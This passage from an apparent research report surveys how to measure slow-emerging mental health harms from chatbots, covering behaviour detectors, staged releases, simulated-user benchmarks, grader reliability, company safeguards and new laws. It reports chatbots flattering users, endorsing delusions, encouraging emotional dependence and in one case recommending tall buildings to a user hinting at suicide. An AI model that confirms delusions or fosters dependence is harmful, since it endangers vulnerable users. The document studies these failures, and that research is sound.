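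Researchers can also measure the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's state. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose this approach because the same affectionate reply may be harmless to one person and harmful to another. The Microsoft team chose eight behaviours to track. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the others, it:

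- suggests that the user should stay or return to meet its own emotional needs;
- presents itself as better than human company or a substitute for it;
- promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence;
- helps the user violate someone else's privacy.

Their detector first uses a lightweight classifier to pick out suspicious replies, then has a language model check them. In a test against human labels, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the true cases, on average across the eight behaviours. It was weakest at detecting claims of emotion. One person provided all the labels, and most of the replies came from artificial test conversations.

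In separate multi-turn conversations, flagged behaviours occurred together and in neighbouring turns far more often than expected by chance, so it is useful to track them across a whole conversation. A panel using such a detector would collect thousands of replies in a few days, enough to compare two models well before anyone became ill. But the study did not measure what happened to users, so it can't show that a model with fewer flags harms fewer people.

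In the 1980s, doctors relied on a misleading surrogate when they gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors. They chose the drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, but a randomised trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. Similarly, a company could train a chatbot never to write "I'll miss you" without making its users any less dependent.

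A surrogate is therefore more useful for delaying a release than for proving it safe. A company can investigate a sharp rise in separation distress without knowing how many people would eventually be harmed. In May 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on such indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

### Pooling several releases

A company could also combine results from successive panels. Seven releases, each tested on 4,800 people per group, would together provide the 33,600 needed to detect a doubling from 0.07%. Researchers would compare each new model with the one it replaced, then average the differences, so that changes in the user population don't distort the result.

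Pooling the seven releases would work if they all shared the same fault, such as a memory feature that reinforces delusions. If only one release doubled the risk, the average increase across the seven would be 14%, and detecting it would take about 1.2 million people per group. Pooling is therefore better for studying a feature that persists across releases than for finding one bad model, and its results come after most of the models have been released.

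### Staged release with a comparison group

In a staged release, a company gives the new model to a small share of users, checks the results, and then expands access. If it chooses those users at random, the first stage can also serve as the longer A/B test described earlier. A company with 800 million users has enough people for this, since a group of 33,600 is about 0.004% of them and a group of 2.2 million is about 0.3%.

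Releasing a model in stages also limits the damage. A model that seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 users would harm about three people in a first stage of 33,600, compared with 80,000 if it were released to everyone.

OpenAI already staggers some releases, but not in a way that would reveal slow harm. According to its release notes, GPT-6 began reaching most paying subscribers on 7 October 2026 and free users a day later. One day is too short, and people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't. Axios reports that after the May replacement, paying users could keep the previous model for three months. OpenAI could compare those who kept it with those who switched, but users chose their own group, and those who kept the old model may have been especially attached to it. Offering the choice to a random half of subscribers would have allowed a fairer comparison.

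Monitoring during a release can catch a fault quickly when it is visible in the conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. But to catch a harm that takes three months to develop, the first stage of a release would have to last at least that long. During that time, a company would have to hold back a model that users liked while its competitors released theirs.

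### What drug trials can and cannot teach

Drug regulators have the same problem. Under international guidance, about 1,500 people should generally have taken a drug meant for long-term use before it is approved, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 experiences a particular harm, the rule of three rules out only a rate higher than 1 in 500. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

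Williams and Scurrell consider this surveillance the closest parallel to tracking slow-emerging harms from AI. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report suspected side effects of medicines. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls for companies to monitor mental health risks after release even when a chatbot isn't meant for clinical use. Medical AI is a poor model for such monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

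*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an early collection of 185 reports, shows what such a scheme could provide. Most cases involved ChatGPT, and the harm tended to begin between April and September 2025. The versions in use at the time might explain this timing, but so could growing use and press coverage. Reports can identify a model worth investigating but, like support groups' counts, can't show how often the harm occurs.

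The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug's chemical composition stays the same, while a company may alter a chatbot every few weeks. Many drugs reach patients through a doctor who knows their history and can ask how they are, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Chatbot updates also reach people faster than new drugs do. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days, so three months of surveillance would have found a problem only after hundreds of millions of people had used the model. However, chatbot updates are easier to reverse, and OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version.

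Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so by the 500th interaction a person is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the tenth. Two people who each use it for an hour a day have therefore not received the same dose. This makes it hard to define a safe amount of use, but researchers can still randomly assign people to model A or model B and compare everyone who started with each, however their chatbots changed. The result is an average, which may hide serious harm to a few people.

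### Consent, stopping rules and duty of care

Volunteers can give informed consent only if researchers tell them about the possible harms. But someone who has just read about emotional dependence may watch for it and become less attached than an ordinary user. Hiding the risk would be hard to justify in a study designed to look for it. Giving both groups the same warning keeps the comparison fair, although both may then be more careful than the public.

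A study also needs a rule for when to stop, and checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. If an independent committee checked the accumulating data each week for four weeks and stopped at the first difference significant at 5%, it would halt a harmless model about 13% of the time. Requiring significance at about 1.8% at each check brings this back to 5%. A company might reasonably accept more false alarms, since delaying a harmless model usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous one.

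The company should commit to a rule for acting on the panel's results before it sees them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the MIT–OpenAI study found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Their doubts had some basis, because the finding was a correlation. But the company could have settled that argument before the study began by deciding what result would justify a reminder to take a break.

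Researchers also have a duty to individual volunteers. Kirk and colleagues provided the "Report Harm" button, weekly debriefs and, at the end, an explanation of the study with resources on human–AI relationships. A panel looking for psychosis would need much more. In a group of 33,600, the imperfect detector described earlier would produce about 360 alerts a week. A clinician would have to check all of them, though only about 21 would be real cases.

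Helping these people also changes what the study can measure, because a timely phone call may prevent a breakdown that the researchers planned to count. They can instead count how many people in each group needed help, as long as the clinicians don't know which model each person is using.

Consent is least reliable when it is most needed, because a volunteer who joined while well may become manic and insist that nothing is wrong. When volunteers join, researchers could ask each of them to name someone the researchers may call if that happens.

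## Can simulated users stand in for weeks of real use?

Researchers can use simulated users to test how a chatbot behaves over many turns, or even dozens of sessions, without putting anyone at risk. These tests can't measure whether people become dependent, lonelier or less skilled, because no people take part. They are also imperfect tests of the chatbot, since language models playing users tend to be more talkative, more open and easier to please than real people.

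### How a simulation runs

In a typical simulation, one language model plays the user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third grades the chatbot's replies. Researchers give the first model a persona, for example the woman who sees a code in her electricity bills, with her worries and her way of writing. They can write all her messages in advance, set only the stages she goes through, or give the model a goal and let it improvise. The grader scores each reply against written criteria, such as whether the reply confirmed a false belief.

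Getting a language model to write like a person in distress takes some work. *VERA-MH* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, reports that its early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers instructed later versions to match the persona's style and to leave once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many then left, apparently in frustration. This is more realistic, but testing for harms that take weeks or months to appear also requires simulated users who keep using the chatbot.

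### Simulated decline

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) used the most tightly controlled design. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. The user begins with loneliness, curiosity or anxiety, develops delusional ideas, withdraws from other people and finally asks for help acting on the delusion. The user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in half of the scenarios and only implies them in the other half.

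A grader scored each reply from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it) and counted how many of the last six replies urged the user to seek professional or social support. The table shows average scores for six of the eight models.

| Model | Confirmation of delusions (0–2) | Replies urging support (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 2.62 |
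| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 0.69 |

Across all models, the assistant urged the user to seek support an average of 2.89 times when the user was explicit, but only 1.55 times when the user hinted. In one implicit scenario, the user spoke of needing a "higher perspective" and then asked about tall buildings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended several.

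In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user for 16 turns. They built 30 personas from features of 40 reported cases and ran each in two versions, one distressed and delusional and the other only distressed. The versions otherwise matched, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the delusion.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusional users' beliefs in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. The smaller models were also less protective when users were delusional. When the user spoke of self-harm or hurting someone, OLMo-3-7B urged the user to seek support at least once in 66% of distress-only conversations but in only 22% of delusional ones.

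When the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the delusional turns near the end of the conversation, but they often went along with the delusion anyway. By contrast, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B urged support more often when the user was delusional.

### Replayed conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users. It drew 677 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chats of 18 people in the collection of logs described earlier. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. A grader then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours. For most models, a full run cost between $34 and $228 including grading, far less than a trial with people.

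| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-4o on both measures, but progress has not been steady. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. The test did not include GPT-6.

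The first row of the table makes every model look better than it should. The researchers chose these stretches because the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably be better even from the same model. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85.4% to 36.7% when the researchers ran it again. The original product may also have used memory and hidden instructions that the replay lacked. Comparing the tested models with one another is therefore more informative.

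In *DelusionEval*, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that did not discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Some of these replies may not have been failures, because the user had raised suicide somewhere in the conversation but not always in the message the model was answering. Even so, the rise suggests that a 20-message test understates the problem in very long chats.

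A better-known test, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, uses simulated conversations and nine categories of behaviour. Moore and colleagues report that every model it covered reinforced delusions, but they consider its categories ad hoc.

### Which fixes helped

Aquilina and colleagues tried several fixes on the four open models that had done badly, including having the model assess the user's distress before each reply. In distress-only conversations, this cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% (an odds ratio of 0.36). But the researchers estimated that a delusion multiplied this ratio by 2.69, bringing it to 0.97, so the benefit almost disappeared for the users who needed it most.

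The only fix that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions was to have the model check for delusional beliefs and then write itself advice on how to respond. This fix depended on how well the model could spot delusions, and some models did this poorly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion.

Having the model summarise the conversation before each reply backfired. The odds that it would urge the user to seek support fell by 39%. The researchers suspect that the summaries repeated the delusion. This may matter for memory software, which also works by summarising what users have said.

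These comparisons are harder to interpret than those between delusional and distress-only users because the simulated user reacted to each reply. A fix that changed an early reply also changed everything the user wrote afterwards, so the results combine the fix's effect on the model with its effect on the simulated user.

### Recovering from a bad reply

Most tests ask how often a chatbot gives a bad reply. For long conversations, it is just as important to know what the chatbot does next. Suppose that a chatbot follows a sound reply with a bad one with probability a, and follows a bad reply with a sound one with probability r. In a long conversation, the share of bad replies settles at

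a / (a + r)

because at that level the chatbot goes wrong as often as it recovers. The following numbers are invented.

| | Chance of going wrong (a) | Chance of recovering (r) | Share of bad replies in a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Chatbot B | 4% | 60% | 6% |

Chatbot A goes wrong half as often, so a test that stopped at the first bad reply would favour it. But over hundreds of turns, its user would receive nearly three times as many bad replies. Recovery may be especially hard in delusional spirals, because Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence on its later ones.

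*DelusionEval* partly tests whether a model can recover from earlier bad replies, because the tested model has to continue a conversation that still contains the original chatbot's. This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in 11.9% of its replies in *DelusionEval* but in fewer than 5% in *Lost in Delusion*, where the history contained only its own replies. The two studies also used different graders and chose conversations differently, which could also explain the gap. A model might also contradict another model's mistakes more readily than its own.

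Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose audit of nine chatbots was described earlier, came closest to running a recovery experiment. They found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue with the same chatbot. They also continued the original version for comparison. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies in the edited version scored about 0.4 points lower for concern on a ten-point scale than those in the original, and the gap did not shrink significantly.

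A single bad reply therefore had a lasting but modest effect. The researchers suggest companies could use software to catch such replies and rewrite them before the user sees them. This would prevent some failures, but it wouldn't show whether a chatbot can recover from one the user has already read. To test that, researchers would have to leave the bad reply in place and count the turns until the chatbot told the user it had been wrong. Changing the subject would not count as recovery, because the user might still believe the earlier reply.

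### Who decides how the user declines

A replayed user can't react to a better reply. If GPT-5.4 tells a man that his theory is mistaken, *DelusionEval* discards that reply at the next step and restores the original chatbot's praise, followed by the man's original answer. The test can show that GPT-5.4 would have disagreed, but not whether the man would have calmed down, argued or gone to another chatbot.

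A user who can react may expose other failures. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, describes a chatbot that correctly told a simulated user to seek emergency care. When the user played down the symptom without giving new medical information, the chatbot withdrew its advice.

But someone has to decide how a simulated user will react. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, the user's decline follows four stages that the researchers proposed. In *Lost in Delusion*, the user model chose its own words but still followed a schedule. Every conversation ended with four turns of self-harm or violent intent, so nothing the chatbot said could have prevented the crisis. Changing the pace of the decline made almost no difference, but all three versions fitted into 16 turns.

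Even when the user model improvises, its instructions or training may determine the result. If they lead it to sound more deluded whenever the chatbot agrees, the simulation will show that agreement deepens delusions, but only because that assumption was built in. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit posts and tracked how their delusion-related language changed as they talked to three chatbots. Such a test can show how two language models influence each other's writing, but it doesn't measure changes in anyone's beliefs.

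### Do simulated users write like real ones?

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They collected 1,000 real conversations about tasks such as planning a trip or applying for a job, then had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks.

The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the simulated users based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulated users also gave the chatbot more positive feedback, revealed more about themselves and often expressed joy. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with such users may make chatbots look better than they are.

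Detailed personas made one of these problems worse. The researchers measured how much simulated users differed from real ones in what they disclosed about themselves, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100 (no overlap). GPT-5.2 scored 58 when told only to act as a human user and 92 when given a persona suited to the task. This is a concern for mental health simulations, which rely heavily on detailed personas.

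A model called UserLM, trained on real users' messages, was much closer to real users on most measures. But some of the real conversations in the comparison came from the collection used to train it, which probably helped its results. It also wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation.

The comparison covered people trying to complete tasks, and the differences might be larger or smaller for people in a months-long relationship with a chatbot. If simulated users are also too open about their distress, tests will overstate how well chatbots notice it. The results in *The Psychogenic Machine* are consistent with this, since chatbots did worse with users who only hinted. But simulated users told to provoke failures, such as those of Weilnhammer and colleagues, bias results the other way, making chatbots look worse. So a failure rate from a simulation is not an estimate of how often real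 users encounter the failure.

Experts who assess simulated conversations one at a time usually find them convincing. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians judged 80% of the exchanges they reviewed to be broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% to be clearly artificial. This is consistent with the findings of Liu and colleagues, because a single cheerful, detailed message looks human, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every user writes that way.

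### Checking the graders

Graders do best when they have something concrete to look for. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three language models rated 95 simulated conversations about emergency care. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. But one physician thought the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% of the conversations, the other in 11%, and the panel in none. A grader that overlooks avoidance could miss a chatbot that writes nothing terrible but doesn't address the problem.

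Broader judgments are harder even for clinicians. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their grader's scores for concerning behaviour with 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The correlation between the grader and a clinician was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The grader was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, which is a low standard given how much clinicians disagree. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports similar inconsistency among clinicians and an early grader that was more lenient than they were.

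In *Lost in Delusion*, the grader agreed well with human raters on safety (0.72 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on empathy (0.31 to 0.55). The raters were two of the researchers and three computer science students, so these scores don't measure agreement with clinicians.

Scores can also depend on which models play the users and grade the replies. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude models did both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's test with GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90 on the ten-point scale, still well below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original audit. Favouritism by the Claude models alone does not explain Sonnet's lead, but its near-perfect score did depend on which models ran the test.

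### Sixty sessions with a memory

Nearly all these simulations consist of one conversation of 10 to 20 turns. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 sessions for each user. The researchers built personas from 22 people's donated chat histories, each covering at least six months. A language model then played each persona in conversations with an assistant that stored facts about the user, along with dated summaries of earlier chats. Halfway through, the researchers introduced a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. In some runs, the simulated user brought up the crisis again in one to three later sessions.

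The assistant gave plainly bad advice in about 2% of the graded sessions. It much more often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up or planning the next step. When the user never mentioned the crisis again, the researchers recorded such omissions in 83% of sessions for anxiety, 61% for self-harm and 59% for suicidal thoughts. The rates were lower when the user brought the crisis up again, but the rate for anxiety was still 67%.

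The assistant also sometimes pushed long-term plans before the user was ready. This happened in 7.4% of its advice after a crisis, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same simulated history. A test of single replies would miss this, because advice to find a therapist can be sensible one week and badly timed another.

The study is narrower than its 14,256 simulated histories might lead readers to think. The researchers varied the tone, health knowledge and crisis of the same 22 people, and tested only one assistant model, Gemma 4 31B. They also chose how users would recover, making half of the later conversations about the crisis hopeful and the users in the rest stalled, mixed or falsely cheerful. Some omissions may not be faults, because, as Min and colleagues point out, some people would not want an assistant to bring up a past crisis unprompted.

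Longer simulations are technically possible. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of memory software, generated three-month histories averaging 1,991 sessions per persona, or about 22 a day. It tested whether assistants remembered and updated facts correctly, but not whether they caused harm. Researchers could use similar histories to test whether an assistant becomes more flattering, or a companion character more possessive, after hundreds of sessions.

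### What only people can show

A simulation of any length measures what the chatbot does, not how using it changes people. Researchers could give a simulated user a loneliness questionnaire after the sixtieth session, but its answers would reflect the persona and what the model had learned about how lonely people write, and the simulated user has no friends to stop seeing. A simulated student who gets every answer from a chatbot loses no skill, because the model playing the student normally stays the same between sessions. A simulation could have confirmed that the chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was warm, but not that people would grow sadder about parting from it.

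A simulation can reveal some of these harms better than others. Delusional spirals and escalating role-play depend partly on what the chatbot writes, so a simulation can at least detect the chatbot's contribution. Loneliness and loss of skill can follow from a series of good replies, so a grader reading those replies would find nothing wrong.

Even for delusions, nobody knows how much a better simulation score reduces harm to real users. Aquilina and colleagues write that only a study of real interactions, with clinical oversight, could show whether a given pattern of replies makes psychosis worse. For more common effects, such as attachment, researchers could take two models with very different simulation scores, randomly assign volunteers to use one for several weeks, and check whether those given the worse-scoring model fare worse.

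## How have companies and governments responded?

Companies have mostly changed how their chatbots reply and who may use them, while governments have mostly written rules to protect children. In OpenAI's tests, its newer models give fewer bad replies to people in distress, but the tests don't show whether those people fare any better. No law passed so far clearly requires a company to follow the same users for weeks or months.

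### OpenAI's changes since August 2025

Companies responded first with break reminders. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. From that day, ChatGPT showed people in long sessions a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break. The example in the announcement has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label offers a way to stop. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last before the pop-up appeared.

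The same announcement promised a change to address the weakening of users' judgment. If someone asked whether to leave a boyfriend, for example, ChatGPT would ask questions and help them weigh the options instead of giving an answer.

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that software would soon move some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before replying. OpenAI said such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. The change may help, but extra reasoning time made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval*, the test that replayed real delusional conversations.

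OpenAI also announced parental controls that let a parent link to the account of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. These controls do not apply to adults or to teenagers who never link an account, and testers have since reported alerts that did not arrive.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but quickly restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The withdrawal ended access to the model at the centre of the first lawsuits, but it is unclear how the people who had relied on it fared afterwards.

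### What the October 2025 scores measure

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians and published three kinds of before-and-after comparison. Each figure below is the reduction in replies that broke the company's guidelines.

| Subject of the conversation | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 |
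|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 89% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 42% | 80% |

The first column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI gave. On suicide and self-harm, for example, failures fell from 23% to 9% of replies, a 61% reduction.

All three methods show improvement, but clinicians found less of it than the automated test measured. The different starting points may explain some of the gap, since August's GPT-5 could have been worse than GPT-4o on these subjects. The automated test may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI used the same written guidelines to train the model and to define a good reply. Clinicians' judgments are an imperfect standard too, as they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies.

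None of the columns measures users' health. A 42% reduction in bad replies about emotional reliance does not mean 42% fewer dependent users, because someone can become dependent through hundreds of replies that are each judged acceptable. To measure changes in users' health, OpenAI would have to ask the same people about their sleep, friendships and distress before the update and again months later.

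OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model, which may be the more lasting change. A model as flattering as the April 2025 GPT-4o update might now fail a required test, though these tests still examine conversations rather than the people who use the model.

### Notes that carry a warning between conversations

OpenAI's safety summaries, announced in May 2026, come closest to addressing harm that emerges slowly. Suppose a girl writes on Monday that she can't go on, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. On its own, Thursday's question could come from a careful parent, so a separate model trained for safety work writes a short factual note about Monday's conversation, which ChatGPT can take into account on Thursday.

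OpenAI reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult test conversations after the updates.

| Type of risk | One long conversation | Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The company did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat a crime novelist as a danger to others.

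The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help the woman who sees a code in her electricity bills unless she became dangerous to herself or someone else. Extending them to delusions may be difficult. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise a conversation before each reply, the models less often urged delusional and distressed users to seek support. OpenAI also keeps the summaries only for a limited, unspecified time, so they might expire during a decline as long as the seven months alleged in Adam Raine's case.

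### Age limits at other companies

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, and it limited those users to two hours of chat a day until then.

The cut-off gave researchers a chance to study what happens when people stop using AI characters. They could have compared 17-year-olds, who lost their characters, with 18-year-olds, who kept them, since the two groups are otherwise much alike. They would have needed to survey both groups before the cut-off and account for teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another platform.

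Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Google lets parents turn off its Gemini chatbot for children under 13. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be adults and has added software that looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a link to human help. An age limit that works can reduce exposure, but it does not make the product safer for adults, and most of the delusion cases involved adults.

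### The first American laws

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The law, which covers adults as well as children, requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also state that it is not human at the start of a conversation (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours during continued use (New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025)).

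California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a similar crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users known to be minors, it also requires a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue (California Legislature's *CA SB243*).

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts (Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). The number will be hard to interpret, because a drop in referrals could mean that fewer users are suicidal or that the detector is missing more of them.

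An earlier draft would also have required regular independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither would have shown how users fared over time, but the count would at least have measured the chatbot's behaviour.

### The laws that begin in 2027

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026. It applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to cover some general-purpose assistants. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before because it might have effectively banned children from using the technology.

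The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for users under 18, which only a parent can change:

- no more than one hour in a single session;
- no more than two hours a day with all of the company's companion chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no memory that uses earlier conversations in later ones, with an exception for some 16- and 17-year-olds.

Under the exception, a company may turn memory on by default for older teenagers only if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from weakening. The law mentions limits on multi-turn conversations as an example, which shows that the legislators had conversation drift in mind.

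Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or flattering a child more than the context warrants. The list matches several mechanisms identified in experiments. The time limits have less support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of the chatbot produced more attachment even though participants used them for at most ten minutes a day, and a two-hour limit allows twelve times that.

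The law's timetable appears to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't begin until 1 July.

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) says the law goes further than earlier restrictions. The law covers generative AI systems that hold ongoing conversations in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other subjects.

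The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 chatbot features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, encourage secrecy or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It also may not use anything personal that a minor told it more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

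The memory rule should prevent some of the sycophancy that stored profiles cause. But it has no safety exception, so it appears to forbid OpenAI's safety summaries for teenagers in New York. If a boy mentioned suicide on Monday, the chatbot could not ask him on Tuesday how he was feeling. Clinicians in the simulation by Min and colleagues saw the lack of such follow-up as a failure. California's law avoids this conflict because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue detailed regulations, which might resolve the problem.

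### China and Italy

China has the broadest rules on emotional dependence. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). The rules protect adults as well as children, and they cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction but not assistants for work or study.

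China's rules on AI companion bots require providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene when someone is in extreme distress (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The rules also ban excessive flattery and encouraging dependence in ways that damage a user's real relationships, according to a Chinese news report (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026).

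To detect dependence, a provider has to look at how a person uses the service over time. That could produce the kind of data this field lacks, but under the rules, providers use it to trigger a pop-up. Xinhua reports that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their AI agent features shortly before the rules took effect, so some users may have lost features instead of getting safer ones.

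Italy acted earlier, using privacy law. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for lacking effective age checks and a valid legal basis for using the data. The case shows that a regulator can stop a companion service quickly without proving that it harmed anyone's mental health, but because no such proof was needed, the case produced little evidence about harm.

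### Inquiries, letters and bills in the United States

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet. The FTC asked about effects before and after release, but it could only obtain evidence the companies already had.

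In September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to concerns about AI agents that hacked outside websites, so the investigation may reveal little about companionship or dependence.

In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general also wrote to companies to warn them about harm to children, including sexualised conversations. In a letter that December, dozens of attorneys general directly addressed sycophantic and delusional replies and asked for safety tests before release and independent audits. These requests went further than most of the laws but were not binding, and states have since turned to lawsuits.

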